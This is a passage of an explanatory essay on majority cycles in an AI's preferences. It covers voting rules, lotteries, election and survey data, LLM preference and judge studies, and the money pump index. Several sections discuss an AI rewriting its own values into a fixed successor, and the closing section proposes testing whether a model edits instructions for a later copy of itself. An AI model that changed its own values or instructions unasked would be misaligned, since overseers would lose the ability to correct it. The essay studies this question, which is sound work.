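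Another reasonable requirement is that if every option in one group beats every option in another, the new ranking should keep the first group above the second. The method of fewest changes meets this requirement. niplav conjectures that Hodge decomposition also does when all preferences have equal strength, and computer checks of every pattern on up to five options support this. When preferences are weighted by vote margins, Hodge decomposition can violate the requirement because it gives the Borda ranking, which can put the school above the clinic even when the clinic beats both other policies.

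### Three repairs, three policies

Adding up the utilities assumed earlier gives yet another result, in which the road ranks first, the clinic second and the school third.

| Method | Information it needs | Resulting ranking | Majorities it overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Which policy wins each vote | Three-way tie between the rankings in the Condorcet set | One, but not which one |
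| Hodge decomposition with equal strengths | Which policy wins each vote | All three policies level | None reversed, all three erased |
| Ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule | The margins | Clinic, school, road | 60 for road over clinic |
| Hodge decomposition with margins, Borda count | The margins | School, clinic, road | 65 for clinic over school, 60 for road over clinic |
| Sum of utilities | How strongly each person feels, on a common scale | Road, clinic, school | 75 for school over road |

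The two methods that use only the winner of each vote can't rank any of the policies above the others, and neither could any other method that uses only the winners. If we rename the clinic as the school, the school as the road and the road as the clinic, the majority relation stays the same. So any reason it provides for ranking the clinic first applies equally to the school and the road. An AI that has only the majority relation can't work out which policy to favour, however intelligent it is, because its values don't contain an answer.

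Extra information breaks the tie, but voting methods that use it can still disagree. Ranked pairs and the Borda count use the same margins but choose different policies. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, ranked pairs puts B first, the Borda count puts C first, and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. The AI therefore needs a principle for deciding how to use the extra information. Someone who wants to overrule as few people as possible will choose the clinic, and someone who cares how much people lose will choose the road.

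### Drawing the successor by lot

Drawing one of the three successors at random might seem neutral. The AI would become that successor and keep its values from then on. This avoids the problem maximal lotteries have after the draw, because a successor that ranks the clinic first won't want to swap it for the road. This leaves open whether the constituents would vote for the draw.

Suppose three groups of equal size have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at m and their last at 0, with m between 0 and 1. A draw that gives each option an equal chance is then worth (1 + m)/3 to everybody. If the alternative is a successor that is certain to pick A, the group that ranks A first prefers that successor, and the group that ranks A last prefers the draw. The group that ranks A second gets m from the certain successor, so it prefers the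 draw if m is less than (1 + m)/3, which means m is less than one half. The draw therefore beats each certain successor by two groups to one if people value their second choice at less than half their first, and loses to each by the same margin if they value it at more than half.

So the draw has a chance only when people don't think much of their second choice. Let m be 0.2.

| | Ranks A, B, C | Ranks B, C, A | Ranks C, A, B |
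|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B for certain | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Equal draw | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The equal draw beats every certain successor, but it loses to a coin toss between A and B, because two groups gain from leaving C out and can outvote the third. The lotteries also form a cycle, since the toss between A and B loses to a toss between B and C, which loses to a toss between C and A, which loses to the toss between A and B.

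The result also holds for values other than 0.2. Whatever lottery the AI uses, the three groups' expected values add up to 1 + m, so a change can help two groups only by hurting the third. Some such change is always available, and a majority will support it. Even at one half, where the equal draw ties with each certain successor, a lottery that gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30% beats it. This is consistent with the theory of maximal lotteries, which compares lotteries by their expected margins. A lottery that is unbeaten by that measure can still lose when people vote according to their own expected utility.

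The original three groups would also reject their maximal lottery. Under the assumed utilities, the lottery is worth 0.47 to each of the 35, while the road is worth 0.9. They would therefore join the 25 in voting for a road-first successor, which would win by 60 to 40.

A random draw can still be useful, because if the AI commits to one that nobody can tamper with, nobody can pick the winner by arranging the order of proposals. But the AI would be choosing the draw because it is fair or hard to manipulate, and the majority relation includes neither aim unless the constituents vote for them.

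### Methods that choose themselves

Perhaps the AI should adopt a method that would select itself when used to choose among methods. A method that selects a different one seems to fail by its own standards, so this requirement might rule out some candidates.

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that the test is far too strict if a rule has to pass it against every possible set of rivals. Among rules that work from rankings, treat all options alike and choose any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships always select themselves. Koray and Slinko later allowed only sensible rivals, which never choose an option when everyone prefers another. If a rule has to pass against a sufficiently varied collection of these, only dictatorships and one other kind of rule pass. The other kind excludes any option that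 everyone would reject in favour of another, then chooses whichever remaining option a particular person likes least.

The test can be much too easy, however, when a rule has only a few rivals. Koray and Slinko describe 19 voters and four candidates for whom the Borda count, plurality voting, a runoff and any rule that follows head-to-head majorities each produce a different winner. When the voters use any one of these four rules to choose among the four, that rule wins.

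Whether one of the AI's methods selects itself depends on which methods are candidates. If the candidates are ranked pairs, the Borda count and the sum of utilities, the vote over methods has the same form as the vote over policies, and each method selects itself. If the candidates are only the Borda count and ranked pairs, the Borda count has to follow the 65 people who prefer the clinic, so it selects ranked pairs. If the candidates are only ranked pairs and the sum of utilities, ranked pairs follows the 60 people who prefer the road, so it selects the sum of utilities.

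The sum of utilities never rejects itself, as long as its scales stay fixed, because no rival can produce a higher total. Koray's theorem doesn't cover the sum, which uses more than rankings. The AI can't use this test to decide which scale to use, because the sum with the doubled scale chooses the clinic and never rejects itself either.

### Who could steer the choice

The AI's own values don't determine which consistent values it would choose, so something else must. Designers can influence the choice through the rule or scale they pick. An outsider could influence it by choosing when to suggest each rewrite, and a bloc of constituents could do so by misreporting their rankings. Steering a rewrite is also much more rewarding than running a money pump, because it produces a successor that will defend the result, while a broker has to come back for each fee.

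The AI can avoid some of this by choosing a method before it knows which cycles it will face. Suppose the constituents expect many cycles like this one, and each thinks they have a 40% chance of being in the group that ranks the clinic first, 35% the school and 25% the road. Each constituent's expected utility per decision is then 0.565 if the AI adds up utilities, 0.425 if it uses ranked pairs and 0.39 if it uses the Borda count. All 100 would vote to add up utilities, so there would be no cycle among rewrites.

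The agreement depends on people not knowing whether they will gain or lose from each decision. It also requires the stakes to be similar across decisions, so that a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. A group that expected to be among the 40 every time would get nothing from a long series of roads and would go back to voting for the clinic.

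## How common majority cycles are and whether AI systems show them

An AI has to break a cycle only if its constituents' preferences form one. How often that happens depends mostly on the number of options, the number of voters and how similar the voters' rankings are.

### Random rankings

Theorists usually start by assuming impartial culture, which means that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. With many voters, the figure rises to about 8.8%.

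If the three majority verdicts were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, and the chance would be 25%. But each voter has a consistent ranking, so anyone who supports two of the verdicts in a cycle must oppose the third. Any two of these verdicts therefore have a negative correlation, of −1/3 for a single random voter, and the chance of a cycle in a very large electorate is

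1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Liu and colleagues got a slightly lower figure by assuming instead that every way of dividing a population among the six rankings of three options is equally likely. Their simulation found that about 6% of the divisions produce a cycle. The 40-35-25 split is one of the divisions that do.

Cycles become more common as the number of options grows. With seven options and random rankings, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* puts the chance that there is no Condorcet winner at no more than 37%. Even an electorate with a winner can have a cycle among the other options. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. An AI with those preferences would have an obvious best choice only while the fourth answer was available.

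### Cycles among a language model's answers

A language model can give thousands of different answers to a prompt, many more options than voters ever see on a ballot. Liu and colleagues proved that if at least three people rank n answers at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

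If three people rank 300 answers at random, their majority votes will almost certainly contain a cycle. The answers can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, each with a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of containing a cycle. Because the rankings are random, the order within one group doesn't depend on the order within another, so the chance that none of the groups contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is even lower, because the 300 answers also contain millions of other groups of three.

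A Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three people ranking the answers, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers about halves it.

Rankings of answers are probably not completely random, so Liu and colleagues also proved the result for what they call the Luce model. Each answer has a weight, and each person builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If one answer has twice the weight of another, on average two thirds of people will prefer it. Cycles still become almost certain as answers are added, as long as all the weights stay between two fixed limits.

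This result is weaker than it may sound, because it holds the number of people fixed while the number of answers grows. In the Luce model, each person is more likely to vote for the answer with the higher weight. If the answers stay fixed and enough people vote, the majorities will therefore follow the order of the weights, which contains no cycle. When one answer has twice the weight of another, a panel of three people prefers the lower-weight answer 26% of the time, while a panel of 101 almost never does. Unless some weights are equal, the cycles in this model come from asking too few people, and an AI that served millions wouldn't have many.

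Some of the cycles would also be trivial. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled answers often include many rewordings of the same answer, and that people's preferences between them may be minor and idiosyncratic. Random rankings are most plausible in these cases, but an AI loses little if it can't settle on one of 50 paraphrases.

### Why shared orderings prevent cycles

Cycles arise only when people disagree in a particular way. Suppose people judge three policies by their position on a single line, such as left to right or cheap to expensive. Each person has a favorite point on the line and likes policies less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Nobody then ranks the middle policy last, because each person prefers it to at least one of the other two.

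The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. If people are lined up by their favorite policies, the middle person's favorite beats any policy to its right, because that person and everyone further left prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to policies on its left. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that an odd number of voters guarantees a Condorcet winner. With an even number, some option wins or ties every vote.

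The clinic, the school and the road can't be arranged on a line that fits everyone's preferences, because each is somebody's last choice. If the 25 people who rank the road first moved the school up to second and the clinic down to last, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked, with the school in the middle. The school would then beat the clinic 60 to 40 and the road 75 to 25. The cycle would disappear even if only 16 of the 25 changed, because the school would still beat the clinic 51 to 49. The other nine still wouldn't fit the line.

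Adding a second dimension can bring cycles back. People may care about both a project's cost and which neighborhood it serves, and then only a very unlikely symmetry in their preferences guarantees a winner. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) explain in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that without this symmetry, a cycle of three can spread through the whole set of options. Even so, preferences in several dimensions are much less prone to cycles than random ones. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters had spatial preferences of a kind common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% of the time with 50.

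### Elections and surveys

Public elections produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Number of votes held | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
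| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 5,884 |

Fewer than 1% of the elections in the first three rows lacked a winner, compared with 26% of the online polls. The polls that did have a winner averaged nine options and only 33 voters. Exact ties are common with so few voters, and they can leave a poll without a winner even when there is no cycle. If each of 34 voters is equally likely to prefer either of two options, they will split exactly in half about 14% of the time. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on how often cycles prevented a winner, and the true figure could be much lower.

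Barbaro and Kurella examined national elections using surveys from 59 countries, in which more than 400,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking. They found that a cycle prevented a winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011.

They then tested whether these results could be due to sampling error. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples from the survey's own respondents and repeated the count. About a quarter of the Peruvian samples contained a cycle. But when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, no sample contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat all the other candidates in 96.7% of them. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that the paradox has "virtually no empirical relevance" in such elections. They did find four elections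 with a cycle among the losing candidates. Such a cycle doesn't affect who should take office, but it would matter to an AI that might later have to choose among the losing options.

Their explanation is that a few political divisions, or even just one, shape how people see parties. This may not apply to an AI's decisions. Voters compare a handful of parties that compete on familiar issues, whereas an AI might compare thousands of plans that affect people's health, work and neighborhoods in unrelated ways.

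Rankings from outside politics suggest that this difference matters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) assembled many kinds of data that can be treated as votes, including results from the Tour de France and Formula 1. One option beat all the others in 86% of cases, and in another 8% some option won or tied every comparison. In the remaining 6%, every option lost at least one comparison. For rankings of cities, these shares were 37%, 28% and 35%. An AI that compares cities by many separate standards may be more like these city rankings than like an electorate, and if so, it would regularly face cycles.

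### Two cycles in American elections

The best-known cycle in an American public election occurred in the 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, counted the head-to-head votes among the three leading candidates.

| Pair | For the first | For the second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusra Arab against Cam Gordon | 4,324 | 4,098 | 226 |
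| Cam Gordon against Robin Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 73 |
| Robin Worlobah against Yusra Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 19 |

Worlobah won the seat under instant runoff. McCune and McCune had examined more than 200 American elections with ranked ballots, and this was the only one without a Condorcet winner. But voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) suggests that the cycle might have vanished if they could have ranked all five.

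The Oakland election is a cleaner example because it had only three candidates. Todd and Volić report that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Both cycles had at least one very small majority. Ten people changing their minds about Worlobah and Arab would have ended the Minneapolis cycle, whereas the narrowest majority in the 40-35-25 example is 20 points. A broker would find the Minneapolis cycle much harder to exploit, because a fee that deterred ten of Worlobah's 4,056 supporters would reverse that vote.

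The cycle is not easy to repair, even though the result was narrow. Many voters left some candidates unranked, so the win with the smallest lead isn't the one with the fewest supporting votes. If we drop the win with the smallest lead, which is Worlobah's over Arab, Arab comes first. The voting method in *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) would give this result. If we drop the win with the fewest supporting votes, which is Gordon's over Worlobah, Worlobah comes first. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under ranked pairs, which is the result when majorities are measured by supporting votes. An AI that served these voters and decided to sacrifice its weakest preference would still have to choose whether to measure weakness by lead or by supporting votes.

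### Annotators' comparisons

Elections collect each voter's ranking of several candidates, but annotators usually compare pairs of answers, and Halpern and colleagues describe the resulting data as sparse. To find a cycle of three answers, we need comparisons of all three pairs. If the data contain only two answers to each prompt, they can't show a cycle, even if the population's votes on more answers would form one.

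Even with all three pairs, a handful of labels can't distinguish real disagreement from noise. Suppose a population has no cycle. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and four fifths prefer A to C. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair, the three labels will form a cycle whenever the first two people are in the majority and the third isn't, or the other way round. The chance of this is

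(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) ≈ 18%.

The table compares this population with the 40-35-25 example, which has a real cycle. In the last column, 25 randomly chosen people judge each pair and the majority decides.

| Population | Chance of a cycle with 1 label per pair | Chance with 25 labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| No real cycle | 18% | 0.2% |
| The 40-35-25 example | 33% | 79% |

A cycle is weak evidence that the population has cyclic preferences when each pair has one label, but strong evidence when each pair has 25, because the first population would almost never produce one. A count of cycles in annotators' data is hard to interpret unless we also know how many people judged each pair. Counting cycles in data with one label per pair would exaggerate how common cyclic preferences are. Training a reward model on the same data would hide them, because a reward model can't represent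 a cycle.

A real cycle could arise among people who each have a consistent ranking, or it could come from people who are inconsistent themselves, like the 17 students in May's experiment. Researchers can't tell which by collecting more labels. They have to ask the same people about all three pairs, preferably more than once. The difference matters for an AI that wants to respect its constituents, because in the second case some of them don't have a clear view about what it should do.

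### What language models prefer

A language model could have cyclic preferences even if its annotators' majorities were consistent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested models for cycles among groups of three outcomes. They gave each model pairs of written outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and asked which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first.

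More capable models had fewer cycles. The rate fell below 1% for the largest ones, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The study covered open and commercial models up to about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much more capable models have since replaced these, so its figures may not describe current systems.

Even if only 1% of groups of three were cyclic, a list of 500 outcomes would contain about 200,000 cycles, because it has more than 20 million such groups. In many of these cycles, the model may be nearly indifferent between the outcomes, so a broker could charge very little for each swap. The model also gives up nothing by answering, so its answers don't show what it would do if it had to pay to act on a preference.

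Models have also shown inconsistency in the more practical task of judging other models' work. Developers often measure a new model by having a strong model compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline. This works well only if models that do better against the baseline also win when the judge compares them directly with models that do worse. Xu and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), with GPT-4-Turbo among the judges. They found cycles in the verdicts, and the ranking of models depended on which model served as the baseline.

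To address this, the researchers had the judge compare every pair of models and then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with people's votes on a public comparison site from 95.0% to 96.4%. The scores imposed an order on the judge's verdicts, as a reward model does with annotators' choices, but the judge was just as inconsistent as before.

These results are compatible because the tasks are different. A model can have fairly stable opinions about broad outcomes and still be inconsistent when it compares two long answers that are good in different ways. Neither study tested an AI that takes its preferences from majority votes. A model with consistent opinions of its own would still end up with a cycle if its designers told it to follow the majority of 100 people with the rankings in the example.

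### Measuring how much a pump could extract

A count of cycles gives a preference worth a penny the same weight as one worth a million dollars. The money pump index, which Echenique and other economists introduced in 2011, takes the stakes into account. It uses a person's purchases to estimate how much a trader could have made from their inconsistency, as a share of what the person spent.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a short example of such purchases. Suppose the two goods are bread and milk.

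1. In the first week, bread costs $1 and milk $2. A shopper buys one loaf and two bottles for $5. Two loaves and one bottle would have cost $4.
2. In the second week, bread costs $2 and milk $1. The shopper now buys two loaves and one bottle, again for $5. One loaf and two bottles would have cost $4.

The shopper buys a different basket each week, and each time it costs $1 more than the other one. A trader could buy the cheaper basket each week and sell the shopper the more expensive one. After two weeks, the trader would have bought and sold the same goods and made $2. The shopper spent $10 in total, so the index for this cycle is 2/10, or 20%. The shopper could have saved the $2 by buying the two baskets in the opposite order.

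Longer records contain many cycles, and the usual approach is to average the index over all of them. In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) gives an example of three purchases whose cycles have index values of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average about 19%. An exact average soon becomes impossible to calculate, because 25 purchases have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead samples small sets of cycles from which all the others can be constructed, and corrects for some cycles turning up more often than others. Applied to the supermarket purchases of 396 households with inconsistent choices, the method took seconds and gave results close to earlier estimates based on short cycles.

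Lanier and colleagues prefer to measure the total a trader could extract from the whole record. They prove that this equals the least the shopper must have overpaid, under any well-behaved utility function that adds up over time. A shopper who has never met a trader may therefore have wasted as much money as a trader would have taken. This supports Omohundro's point that inconsistency can be costly even if nobody exploits it, at least for choices about what to buy at changing prices.

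Researchers can run the same tests on a language model by giving it a budget and a list of prices, then changing the prices and asking again. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made spending decisions about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. Their main measure, which is related to the money pump index, was based on how far the budgets would have to shrink to make the choices consistent. The model was more consistent than a group of human participants, but its consistency depended on how they worded the choices. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also now very old by the standards of the field.

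A money pump index for the AI with 100 constituents might be tiny, even though the AI's preferences are as cyclic as preferences over three options can be. In the simple pump, the AI pays $300 in fees while trading three contracts. If each contract is worth $100,000, the broker gets 0.1% of the value traded.

### Training and self-repair

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in larger models by comparing different models that developers had already trained. They didn't follow one model as it examined and changed its preferences, so the result doesn't confirm Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will repair their own preferences. Larger models may have fewer cycles without ever having noticed one, because they understand the options better, remember more relevant facts or are less sensitive to the wording of a question. Training against reward models could also push their answers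 towards a single order.

In the same study, the researchers deliberately changed a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens, collected its preferences and retrained the model to match them. The retraining would have worked the same way whether or not the model had any reason of its own to change. Omohundro's prediction is about a system that finds a cycle in its values, can change those values and does so to avoid a loss. None of these studies of language models found such a case, and none was designed to look for one.

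In a fairly simple test, researchers could instruct a model to follow the majorities in the 40-35-25 example, give it a budget and present the upfront pump, in which the broker first offers to let it keep the clinic for a fee. They could also let it edit the instructions that a later copy of itself would follow. If the model pays, it is open to exploitation. If it refuses all three offers but leaves the instructions alone, it has found another way to protect itself. If it replaces the majorities with a ranking, the researchers would have to repeat the test without the broker, still letting the model edit the instructions, because it might tidy up contradictory instructions out of habit. They would also want to change the order in which the model reads about the three policies, to see whether that decides which one it ranks first.
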